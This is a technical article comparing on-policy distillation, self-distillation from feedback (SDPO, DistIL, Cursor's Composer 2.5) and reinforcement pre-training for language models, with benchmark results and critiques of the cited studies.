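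Supervised fine-tuning on teacher text also gives the student a target at every token, but only in contexts from the teacher's writing. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October 2025, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by training the student in contexts from its own attempts.

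Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but it gives only one reward for each, shared by all its tokens, so the reward doesn't show which tokens caused a mistake. In an example from the post, a small Qwen model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, overlooking that the ice melts. The teacher's probabilities give the largest penalties to tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, because it follows predictably from the text before it.

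Despite this difference, on-policy distillation is mathematically close to reinforcement learning. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward at every token and a KL penalty of fixed strength. The reward is the log ratio of the teacher's probability for the token to a reference model's, where the reference model can be, for example, the student before training. Thinking Machines Lab could therefore reuse its reinforcement learning program and change little except the source of the score.

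Many developers save computation by calculating the log ratio only for the token the student wrote. In the example above, this gives +0.336, −0.693 or 0, depending on the token. The average over many samples is still 0.097, but the standard deviation is 0.41, about four times as large. DeepSeek says this noise often makes training unstable, so V4's training uses the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens instead. Storing all those probabilities for every teacher would take too much memory, so DeepSeek stores each teacher's last internal state at each position and recalculates the probabilities from it when needed.

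It is unclear how much accuracy this adds. *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) did not test the full-vocabulary version because it required too many computing resources. The closest substitute it tested calculates the loss exactly for the student's 16 most probable tokens and uses the sampled token to correct for the rest. A student with 4 billion weights averaged 45.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks with this method and 40.7% with the sampled token alone. Using the 16 tokens without the correction also gave 40.7%, so covering more tokens did not help by itself.

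### Cost and accuracy against reinforcement learning

The best-known comparison comes from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team first trained a small model on teacher text, then improved it either with reinforcement learning or with on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab reprints the results:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher text only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
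| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better on both benchmarks with a tenth of the compute. The Qwen team also reports that distillation raised pass@64, which reinforcement learning often fails to do. However, the 1,800 hours don't include the compute used to train the teacher, a much larger model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. The two methods also used different information, since the reinforcement learning run had no stronger model to learn from.

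Whether the compute used to train a teacher matters depends on what else the developer uses the teacher for. Distillation saved 16,120 GPU-hours on this student. If a teacher took 100,000 GPU-hours to train, distilling seven such students would save more than that. Alibaba distilled six smaller models and wanted the large ones as products anyway, so using them as teachers added almost no training compute. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same procedure for Alibaba's small models that handle images. DeepSeek's specialists are intermediate models for building V4, so a fair comparison with mixed reinforcement learning would have to include all the compute used to train them.

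Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the Qwen result. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 400,000 examples of teacher text, reaching 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with more teacher text would have taken about 2 million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computing, where the higher figure includes the computing needed to generate that text. No one ran the larger training job, so the estimate depends on the trend holding over a fivefold increase in examples.

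Another experiment from the lab separates the effect of the training signal from the advantage of a stronger teacher. The lab trained the 8-billion-weight base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. Each step also took less compute, because distillation works with shorter attempts and smaller batches, and the lab estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute overall. In a variant trained on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, the copy still came close to the teacher's score.

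In these results, distillation adds 1% to 2% to the compute already used for the teacher's 70 steps of reinforcement learning, so the combined process takes slightly more compute than reinforcement learning alone. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and that teaching a known strategy to another model takes much less. This supports DeepSeek's use of distillation to merge specialists, since reinforcement learning has already found their strategies, but it gives no reason to expect that distillation could replace the search.

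### Merging several teachers

DeepSeek does not report a V4 model trained with the old stage, so the effect of the new one cannot be isolated. Comparing the finished V3.2 and V4 models does not isolate it either, because DeepSeek also changed the architecture, optimiser, pretraining data and size. Even before post-training, V4-Pro correctly answered 55.2% of questions on the factual benchmark SimpleQA Verified, compared with 28.3% for V3.2. V4 does show that the method works with more than a trillion weights and more than ten teachers. In DeepSeek's own tests, the finished Pro model scored only slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks.

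A small experiment by Yang and colleagues is closer to a controlled test. They used GRPO to train one copy of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on mathematics and another on code, then distilled both copies into the original model.

| Model | Mathematics, average of 4 benchmarks | Code, average of 3 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Specialist in each domain | 46.0% | 61.2% |
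| Merged by copying specialists' text | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| Merged by on-policy distillation | 46.4% | 60.6% |

The merged model kept almost all of both skills. Training a model to copy the specialists' text worked nearly as well, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having good specialists. The experiment did not include a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code together, which is the comparison that matters most for V4.

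Merging is harder when the teachers are less similar to the student. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on alternating batches of mathematics and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. When the loss compared the student and teacher only on the sampled token, the student reached 90.6% on ALFWorld, close to its teacher's 95.3%. In mathematics, it reached 34.8%, far below its mathematics teacher's 56.0% and slightly below the 36.4% it reached when trained on mathematics alone. Comparing the models on several of the teacher's most probable tokens raised the results to 95.3% on ALFWorld and 41.7% in mathematics. The choice of loss can therefore affect how much performance drops in each domain after merging.

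### When the teacher's probabilities mislead

A series of tokens can make a bad answer even when the teacher gives each one a high probability. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse-KL signal "unhackable", meaning that a student can score well only by behaving in ways the teacher rates as probable, but this is true only token by token. Fu and colleagues found students stuck in repetition loops. Once a phrase had repeated several times, the teacher also gave a high probability to the next repetition, so the loss barely penalised it.

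The usual form of the loss makes this problem worse because it scores each token only on the mismatch at that position. A version that also counted later mismatches in the attempt would penalise a token for leading the student into a loop, but it would be much noisier. Fu and colleagues show that its worst-case variance grows with the fourth power of the attempt's length, while that of the usual form grows with the square. They keep the usual form and reduce the problem by keeping very unlikely tokens out of the student's attempts.

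A more mundane problem is that two models may split the same text into different tokens. The student might write the marker that opens its reasoning as one sequence of tokens while the teacher uses another, so the teacher gives a low probability to a correct token. When Fu and colleagues excluded such markers from the loss, the average mathematics score rose from 36.4% to 40.7%. These averages are noisy because a single AIME set has only 30 problems. On AIME 2024, where the team averaged over 32 attempts per problem, the student started at 10.0% and reached 23.6% with the best method, while the teacher scored 63.3%.

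A teacher with a higher benchmark score does not always improve a student more. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) trained two students, one with 1.5 billion weights and one with 7 billion, separately with each of two teachers. One teacher was a model of the student's own size that had gone through further reinforcement learning. The other was a larger model from the student's family with a higher benchmark score. The students improved substantially with the same-size teachers and very little with the larger ones.

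Hong and colleagues trace this to how well the student's weights can respond to the teacher's corrections. If the corrections at two positions push the same weights in opposite directions, they cancel out, and the student hardly changes however much it differs from the teacher. The strongest corrections from same-size teachers tended to fall on the openings of sentences and on decisions about how to proceed, while those from larger teachers fell more often on technical content, such as digits and mathematical facts. It is plausible that a small model can change how it organises its reasoning more easily than it can acquire missing knowledge.

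Results from other groups fit this pattern. Thinking Machines Lab got slightly better results with an 8-billion-weight teacher than with the 32-billion-weight one it had planned to use. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the 4-billion-weight student averaged 46.5% in mathematics after learning from a copy of itself trained with reinforcement learning, which scored 46.0%. It averaged only 42.6% after learning from a 30-billion-weight teacher that scored 59.7%. These results favour DeepSeek's design, because its specialists start from the same pretrained model and get their skills through reinforcement learning. V4's results may therefore not carry over to a developer who distils from someone else's larger model.

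Hong and colleagues report that on-policy distillation alone can make a weak student's output degenerate, because the teacher's corrections are of little use in the contexts that poor attempts produce. When they trained the student on teacher text first, on-policy distillation then raised accuracy, even when the first phase had barely improved the score by itself. Alibaba's two-phase procedure for its small models follows the same order.

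### Whether a student can pass its teachers

Standard on-policy distillation does not train a student to surpass its teacher, since the loss is zero when the two are identical. A student can still score slightly higher. In one of Fu and colleagues' runs, the student reached 97.7% on ALFWorld, 2.4 points above its teacher, but it averaged 38.6% in mathematics, below the 41.7% of their best run on both tasks. Yang and colleagues' merged model scored 0.4 points above the specialist in mathematics and 0.6 points below it in code. Differences this small are better treated as ties.

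Yang and colleagues therefore changed the target. They measure how the teacher's probabilities differ from those of the model it started as, then train the student to go further in the same direction:

ln(target) = ln(teacher) + (λ − 1) · [ln(teacher) − ln(reference)]

With λ = 1, this is ordinary distillation. In the three-token example, if the reference is the untrained student (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and λ is 1.25, the target is about (0.44, 0.46, 0.10) after rescaling to sum to 1. The teacher gives A a higher probability than B, 0.5 to 0.4, but the student is now trained to give B the higher probability, because reinforcement learning had shifted the teacher's probability from A to B.

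With λ = 1.25, a student distilled from a single specialist outscored that specialist, averaging 48.0% against 46.0% in mathematics and 62.1% against 61.2% in code. A student that learned from both specialists averaged 47.7% in mathematics and 62.0% in code. To check whether the mathematics specialist had stopped training too early, the team gave it another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Its score rose to 46.9%, still below what the student had reached after 50 steps of distillation. Raising λ to 1.5 could destabilise training and lower the scores, probably because it exaggerated large log ratios that did not reflect better reasoning.

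These gains of one or two points required specialists that were the same size as the student and derived from it. With the 30-billion-weight teacher, the adjustment raised the 4-billion-weight student from 42.6% to 45.3%, still more than 14 points below the teacher. The method also doesn't use the correctness of answers, so it has no independent check on whether the direction it exaggerates is good. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested it on larger models. DeepSeek's loss for V4 does not include the adjustment, so V4's merging stage trains the student to match the specialists.

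Distillation may also do little to help a student with problems it cannot yet solve. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested five versions of the method on Qwen3 and Phi-4 models, training only on competition problems that the student currently failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the student's probabilities kept moving closer to the teacher's. The same pipeline raised accuracy by 4.6 points when the training set did not concentrate on failures. Progress on the hardest problems may therefore have to come from the reinforcement learning that produces the specialists, or from a teacher with information about what went wrong in a particular attempt.

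## SDPO and Composer 2.5: learning from written feedback

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student, and a lab training its strongest model may not have one. Self-distillation avoids this by using one model in both roles. The teacher is the model with extra information in its context window, such as an error message about the attempt it has just made, and the student is the same model without that information. For code, the program that runs the tests already produces error messages, which RLVR reduces to a pass or a fail.

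*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method of this kind. SDPO keeps RLVR's loop of attempts and checks, but replaces the single advantage for a whole attempt with a separate one for each token. The software company Cursor used a similar signal to train Composer 2.5, a coding model it released in May 2026, but kept the usual reward and added the signal to it.

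### How SDPO scores each token

One round of SDPO on a programming problem runs as follows.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the question x. Call one of them y.
2. The test program runs the answer and returns feedback f. This could be a "division by zero" error with the line number and the input that triggered it.
3. The training program builds a second prompt from the question and the feedback. If another attempt in the group succeeded, it adds that attempt as a sample solution.
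4. The training program passes the original answer through the model again, under the new prompt. The model writes nothing new. The program only records the probabilities that the model now gives to each token of the answer and to the alternatives at each position.
5. The program adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the feedback move towards its probabilities with it.

The last step reduces this loss:

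L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ stopgrad π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

Here π is the model, y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t, and the dot stands for every token that could come next. This is the same reverse KL divergence that DeepSeek used to merge its specialists, except that the teacher is the same model with the feedback in its context. "Stopgrad" means the program treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed numbers. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by teaching the model to ignore the feedback.

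The loss amounts to reinforcement learning with this advantage for token v at position t:

Aₜ(v) = ln[ π(v | x, f, y₍<t₎) / π(v | x, y₍<t₎) ]

Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 0.6 when it wrote the answer, but gives it 0.1 after seeing the error message. The token's advantage is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, so training makes it less probable. If an alternative token's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.5, its advantage is about +2.3, whereas GRPO would give it no direct signal. A token whose probability stays the same has an advantage of zero.

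In one example, an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model had to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It used a range ending at n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." When the model rescored its answer with this feedback, but without a corrected program, it gave lower scores mainly to the few tokens that set the end of the range, where the mistake was.

Rescoring adds little time because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel but must generate new text one token at a time. To save memory, Hübotter and colleagues compare only the 20 or 100 most probable tokens at each position and treat the rest as one group.

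The teacher shares its weights with the student, so it changes as the student learns, which can make training unstable. When the team used the current weights directly as the teacher, training eventually diverged, and the best score on a programming benchmark was 36.1%. Freezing the teacher at its starting weights gave 48.8%. A teacher that followed the student slowly, as a moving average of its weights, reached 49.3%, and one that blended the current and starting teachers' probabilities reached 50.6%. A fixed teacher therefore gave most of the gain, and letting the teacher improve added at most 1.8 points.

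### Results against GRPO

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competition programming problems from early 2025. The Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, with its reasoning mode switched off, scored 27.9% before training. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, averaged over three runs. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated attempts as GRPO used. The GRPO baseline was an improved version of the algorithm, and two other RLVR algorithms did no better than it.

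The model practised on the same 131 problems that the team used for evaluation. A random half of the tests for these problems provided feedback during training, and the full set decided the final score. The result therefore shows how fast a model learns to solve problems it is practising, but is little evidence of how well it would solve new ones. The team's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 is also unfair, because that model scored 40.5% without such practice.

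A second set of experiments used only a mark for the final answer, with no written feedback, but it did keep training and test questions separate. When an attempt failed, the teacher received a successful attempt from the same group. The tasks were answering undergraduate science questions and choosing the right call to a software tool. Each run lasted five hours on a machine with four Nvidia GH200 processors, and the table gives the best accuracy reached in that time.

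| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo 3 7B, GRPO | Olmo 3 7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

Hübotter and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO, although the figures in the table average 70.0% and 66.8%. GRPO scored higher in biology with both models and in tool use with Olmo. Chemistry accounts for about nine-tenths of SDPO's lead, and without it the average lead is 0.4 points. The largest gap, for Olmo in chemistry, shrank from 23.3 points to 12.3 when the team tuned both methods separately for each model and task.

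Differences of a few points may not be reliable either. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) reran SDPO on the same biology task, and Qwen3-8B reached 63.6% instead of 56.8%, which would put SDPO ahead of GRPO. The evidence that SDPO has a large advantage without written feedback comes mostly from one subject.

SDPO also seems to harm other abilities slightly less than GRPO does, though the harm is small with both. After training on the programming problems, the average score on four tests of instruction following, writing and general knowledge fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO.

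### How much the error messages contribute

SDPO gives the training program more information than GRPO does, and it spreads credit unevenly over the tokens. To separate the effects of these two differences, the team averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token received the same value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO on the programming problems. Giving each token its own value worked better, and giving values to the 100 most probable alternatives at each position worked best.

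The team also varied what the teacher saw, and measured the student's accuracy after up to 60 training steps.

| Information given to the teacher | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test output | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's original attempt | 44.5% |

Error messages alone did no better than GRPO, which reached 41.2% after 80 steps. The gain came from combining them with a successful attempt. Adding the original attempt to the prompt made results worse because the teacher then stayed too close to it.

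This matters most on hard problems, where the model may have no successful attempt to learn from. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO with one attempt per problem instead of eight, so the teacher was never given another attempt. Accuracy fell substantially on a task of labelling financial terms in company filings. They suggest that an error message shows that something failed, but often not which decision caused it.

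Their method, RESD, has the model write a short diagnosis of each failure before it acts as the teacher. The model also keeps a list of general lessons and marks them as helpful or harmful in later attempts. The training program deletes lessons that do more harm than good. With these additions, one attempt per problem was enough to recover the lost accuracy.

The largest gain came on a task that the model, a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3, could hardly do at first. It had to write programs in a small special-purpose language to check whether a tape contained a given pattern. After one pass through 742 training problems, the better of two SDPO versions solved 0.57% of test problems per attempt, while RESD solved 35.8%. RESD also improved faster early in training than GRPO did with eight attempts per problem. But comparing only the number of attempts overstates RESD's efficiency, because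 the model also has to generate the diagnoses and lessons. Zhang and colleagues expect rewards to remain useful once the model succeeds often enough.

A model also has to be good enough to use the feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO on the programming problems was small for Qwen3 models with under a billion weights and grew with size up to 8 billion, the largest that Hübotter and colleagues tested. With an older 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Combining the two methods' advantages, with GRPO's counting for 90%, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones. The trend with model size is encouraging for commercial models, which are much larger and better at using their context, but it comes from small models on one benchmark. Larger models would also start with higher scores and have less room to improve.

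### Training on revised answers

A model can also use feedback to write a better second answer, which then serves as training text. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, for critiques that are available only during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both answers improved the second but barely changed the first, so it offered little to a user who asks only once. They therefore trained the model to give the revised answer on its first attempt.

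GRPO would calculate each revision's advantage by comparing its reward with the average for all revisions in the group. If the critique is so good that revisions succeed 95% of the time, all eight revisions in a group will be correct in about 66% of cases, and the model will learn nothing from them because every advantage is zero. Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first answers instead. If two of eight first answers and all eight revisions are correct, each revision gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. A correct revision's advantage falls to zero only when the model already gets every first answer right without the critique.

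Their second method trains the model to predict the critique, which also lets it criticise its own answers after training. They report that both methods beat GRPO on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Creative writing is a useful case because no program can check it, although the first method still needs a score for each revision.

Unlike SDPO, this approach trains the model on text it would not have written without help. Hübotter and colleagues tried the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers. It reached 42.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with SDPO's 48.8%, and required twice as much generation. Song and colleagues also found that copying only successful revisions worked less well than their full method, which learns from failed revisions too. Neither result compares SDPO with Song and colleagues' full method.

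### Learning on one unsolved problem

A model can learn from error messages even on a problem it has never solved, where pass-or-fail rewards give it no signal. Hübotter and colleagues tested this by running SDPO on one problem at a time and updating the weights after every 16 attempts. They used nine very hard LiveCodeBench problems, each of which the original 8-billion-weight model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts.

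Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the context window. The conversation filled the context window after about 1,000 attempts, so the oldest feedback had to be dropped, whereas SDPO stored what it had learned in the model's weights. SDPO was the only method to solve one of the problems, which it first did after 321 attempts. On most of the problems, the teacher's success rate was zero at the start, so SDPO could not have been copying solutions the teacher could already produce.

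The abstract's claim that SDPO needs a third as many attempts is true at one point on the curve, where each method has found a solution in 22% of runs. The average number of attempts before the first success was 1,739 for SDPO and 2,180 for repeated sampling, a ratio of only about 1.2. These averages understate the difference somewhat because they count each unsuccessful run as 2,750 attempts. But on four of the nine problems, repeated sampling needed fewer attempts on average. Counting attempts also leaves out the computation SDPO uses to update the model's weights.

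### Composer 2.5: a hint at the point of error

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Its Composer 2.5 model starts from Kimi K2.5, the Chinese company Moonshot's open model with about a trillion weights. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a single attempt by the agent can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bad decision hardly affects the final reward.

Its example is a call to a tool that does not exist. The agent gets a "Tool not found" error, makes hundreds of valid calls afterwards and may still finish the task. To correct the mistake, the training program inserts a short hint just before the bad call, such as a reminder listing the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and valid tools a higher one. The program treats these as the teacher's probabilities and trains the model to match them without the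 hint, for that turn only. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole attempt.

In SDPO, the model has to work out from the feedback where it went wrong. Cursor instead picks the point where the model made a mistake and writes a hint for it. This makes the signal more precise but requires a way to find and describe mistakes, and the post does not explain how Cursor does this at scale. The company used the method for tool use, coding style and communication with users, which test suites measure poorly.

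Cursor says Composer 2.5 is better than its predecessor at long tasks and complex instructions, but it published no comparison between models trained with and without the hints. It made other changes at the same time, including harder training environments and 25 times as many synthetic tasks, so the improvement cannot be credited to the hints.

Outside tests do not show how much self-distillation helped either. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports a score of 63 for Composer 2.5 on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each in its own company's coding tool and at a high reasoning setting. These scores measure a complete product, including the software around the model. Composer 2.5 does show that a company could add self-distillation to a large reinforcement learning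 run and ship the result. To measure the benefit, Cursor would have to train a second copy without the hints and compare, for example, how often each copy calls tools that do not exist.

### When a step towards a better teacher lowers the reward

Self-distillation relies on the assumption that a model is a better guide with feedback than without it. Agrawal and colleagues accept this assumption but show that a training step towards a better teacher can still make the student worse. Their example has three possible answers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The last two columns below show the result of applying a small training step (size 0.1) to the student.

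| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after a reverse-KL step | Student after a cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.386 | 0.410 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.552 | 0.515 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The teacher's average reward is higher than the student's, but the reverse-KL step lowers the student's reward. The step changes the probability p of each answer by

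0.1 · p · [ KL(student ‖ teacher) − ln(p/q) ]

where q is the teacher's probability and the KL divergence is 0.768. The student gives the mediocre answer nine times the teacher's probability, so ln(p/q) is 2.197 and the answer loses 0.064. Most of that goes to the bad answer, which gains 0.052, while the excellent one gains only 0.013. Whether a reverse-KL step helps depends on the quality of the answers that the student overrates compared with the teacher. In this case, the overrated answer was better than the one that replaced it.

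The example covers a single step. With a fixed teacher that the student can match exactly, further training would eventually raise the reward to 0.325. This gives less assurance about SDPO, because its teacher changes during training and its student may never match it.

The proposed repair, DistIL, replaces reverse KL with cross-entropy, weighted by the teacher's probabilities:

L = −Σₜ Σᵥ q(v) · ln p(v)

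As in SDPO, the student writes the text and the teacher rates it. The approach comes from DAgger, a 2011 algorithm in which an expert shows a learner what to do in situations the learner has reached. For a fixed teacher, this loss differs from the forward KL divergence only by a constant, so the main change is the direction of the comparison. A small step now moves every probability, and the average reward, the same fraction of the way towards the teacher's. Agrawal and colleagues prove this assuming that the step doesn't change which contexts the student reaches and that the student's weights can represent the change. Neither assumption holds exactly in a real language model. The loss also works with only text sampled from the teacher, so the teacher could be a person or a closed commercial model.

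DistIL's second change is to penalise each token for mismatches later in the answer as well as the mismatch at its own position, which is the only one SDPO counts. Fu and colleagues had warned that counting later mismatches makes training much noisier, and Hübotter and colleagues tried a version of it without measurable gains. DistIL averages the later mismatches over the rest of the answer to limit the effect of length. On the materials science questions, removing this part lowered accuracy and made training less steady.

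The theoretical case for this second change is weaker. In Agrawal and colleagues' example, a student makes two choices in a row, and counting later mismatches raises its reward from 1/3 to 2/5. But the teacher also earns only 1/3. The student does better because it learns to avoid a first choice after which it cannot match the teacher, and the reward happens to be attached to one of the other choices. If the reward had been attached to the avoided choice, the same training would have lowered the student's reward from 1/3 to 1/5.

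In their experiments, DistIL did better than SDPO on average. The science scores are averages over four subjects after five hours of training.

| Method | Science, Qwen3-8B | Science, Olmo 3 7B | LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.1% | 62.7% | 40.5% |
| SDPO | 73.0% | 68.8% | 46.7% |
| DistIL | 76.1% | 71.9% | 48.2% |

GRPO's science scores are identical to the ones Hübotter and colleagues published, which suggests the team reused them. The other two methods ran on a different type of processor, so the five-hour limit may not have allowed the same amount of training for all three. The lead over SDPO, about three points in science and 1.5 in programming, is more trustworthy.

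### When self-distillation harms reasoning

In some of the same experiments, SDPO did not help or did harm. On the biology questions, the chance that Qwen3-8B solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts fell sharply after about 100 steps of SDPO, but was steadier with DistIL. A developer who stopped early would not have seen this decline, and the best score within five hours does not show it.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained models on 738 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model had failed in all of 512 attempts. The teacher saw a reference solution. GRPO left the models unchanged because they never produced a correct answer to reward. SDPO lowered the smaller model's average from 61.4% to 60.9% on AIME 2024 and from 50.3% to 49.6% on AIME 2025, while DistIL raised the two averages to 65.3% and 55.3%. On such small sets of problems, losses under one point could easily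 be due to chance. SDPO raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in several attempts, from 82.0% to 85.4% on AIME 2024 and from 69.5% to 74.1% on AIME 2025. For Qwen3-8B, SDPO improved both averages by a little over a point. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions lowered the smaller model's AIME 2024 score more than SDPO did, to 55.8%.

More generally, self-distillation may teach a model to sound sure of itself. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues, which found that the method can harm reasoning by suppressing the model's uncertainty. One plausible reason is that a teacher that can see the solution has no need to hesitate or test an alternative, so it gives a low probability to words such as "Wait". The student learns to leave out these steps, even though it will not have the solution when it answers a new question.

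SDPO makes answers much shorter. In the science and tool-use experiments, Qwen3-8B averaged 256 tokens after SDPO and 821 after GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues see this as more efficient reasoning, and one of their examples supports them. On a chemistry question, the model trained with GRPO wrote 5,549 tokens, used "Wait" 25 times, repeated the same calculation and chose the wrong answer. The model trained with SDPO wrote 764 tokens and answered correctly. But they ran these experiments with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off, on questions that may need little checking. Shorter answers are riskier on problems where a model often starts with the wrong approach and has to detect the error without help.

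## Reinforcement Pre-Training and RLP: rewards from ordinary text

Self-distillation still needs a problem and feedback from a test program or a critic. Ordinary text can provide both a problem and its answer. A training program can cut a document at any point, have the model reason about what comes next, and compare the prediction with what the writer wrote. Nobody has to build an environment or collect answers. The model can also attempt the same passage as often as GRPO requires, which avoids the shortage of tasks the model can repeat.

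Three research groups published versions of this idea between June and October 2025. The versions differ in how much text the model has to predict and in what earns a reward. All three groups also applied ordinary RLVR afterwards, so their methods add a stage to the current pipeline rather than replacing RLVR.

### Reinforcement Pre-Training: an exact match with the next token

Dong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft Research, proposed Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). In their example, the text stops after "Electric force grows with charge", and the next word is "size". The model writes a chain of reasoning and then a final prediction. It earns a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. The training program collects eight attempts at each position and updates the model with GRPO.

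Many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so a small model screens the text first. The program keeps only positions where that model's next-token probabilities have high entropy, meaning they are spread across many tokens.

The starting model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, so it had already learned to reason at length. Dong and colleagues trained it on OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. The main run took 1,000 steps of 256 positions each, with several attempts at each position, for a total of at least 2 million attempts. They then measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly in 200 held-out samples from the same set.

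| Method | Easier positions | Medium | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, direct prediction | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Reasoning made the starting model's predictions much worse, probably because the model had learned to solve problems rather than continue documents. Across seven wordings of the prompt, at least one of eight attempts was right in only 8.5% to 19% of cases. More than four-fifths of the early groups of eight would therefore have contained no correct attempt to learn from.

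After training, the model was three to four points more accurate with reasoning than when predicting directly, but each prediction could use up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. A 32-billion-weight model reached about the same accuracy by direct prediction, using a little over twice the small model's compute per token. RPT is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the model on other tasks.

RPT raised accuracy from 51.2% to 56.3% on 200 problems from a separate reasoning set. After RLVR on another 256 problems, the RPT model scored 58.3% and the original 52.7%. RPT also raised accuracy from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, although the score in economics fell by three points.

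The control for these results was weak. Plain next-token training on the same text lowered the starting model's score from 51.2% to 10.7%, presumably because training on short written solutions made it reason less at length. It also used much less computing. A better control would have been RLVR on the final answers to the same OmniMATH problems, with as many attempts. Dong and colleagues did not report one, so their gain could come largely from more reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested general text or a model without prior training in reasoning.

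### RLPT: a sentence with the same meaning

Exact matching is also a strict test, because a text can often continue in several ways. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, a lesson on vectors breaks off after "we can go over some", and the model considers "examples", "steps" and "methods", but only the word the writer used earns the reward. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) raises this as a general objection to rewards from text, since a half-finished sentence, unlike a mathematics problem, has no definite answer.

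RPT's all-or-nothing reward also favours naming the most likely word, whereas ordinary pretraining rewards accurate probabilities for all of them. Suppose writers would choose the three words 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A model that always picks the most common one gets an average reward of 0.5, while a model that guesses in those proportions gets 0.38.

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) relaxed the strict matching requirement. In its method, RLPT, the model predicts a whole sentence, and a second language model judges whether the prediction means the same as the beginning of the real continuation. In one of RLPT's two tasks, the model continues a text, as in RPT. In the other, it fills in a missing sentence and can also see the sentence after the gap.

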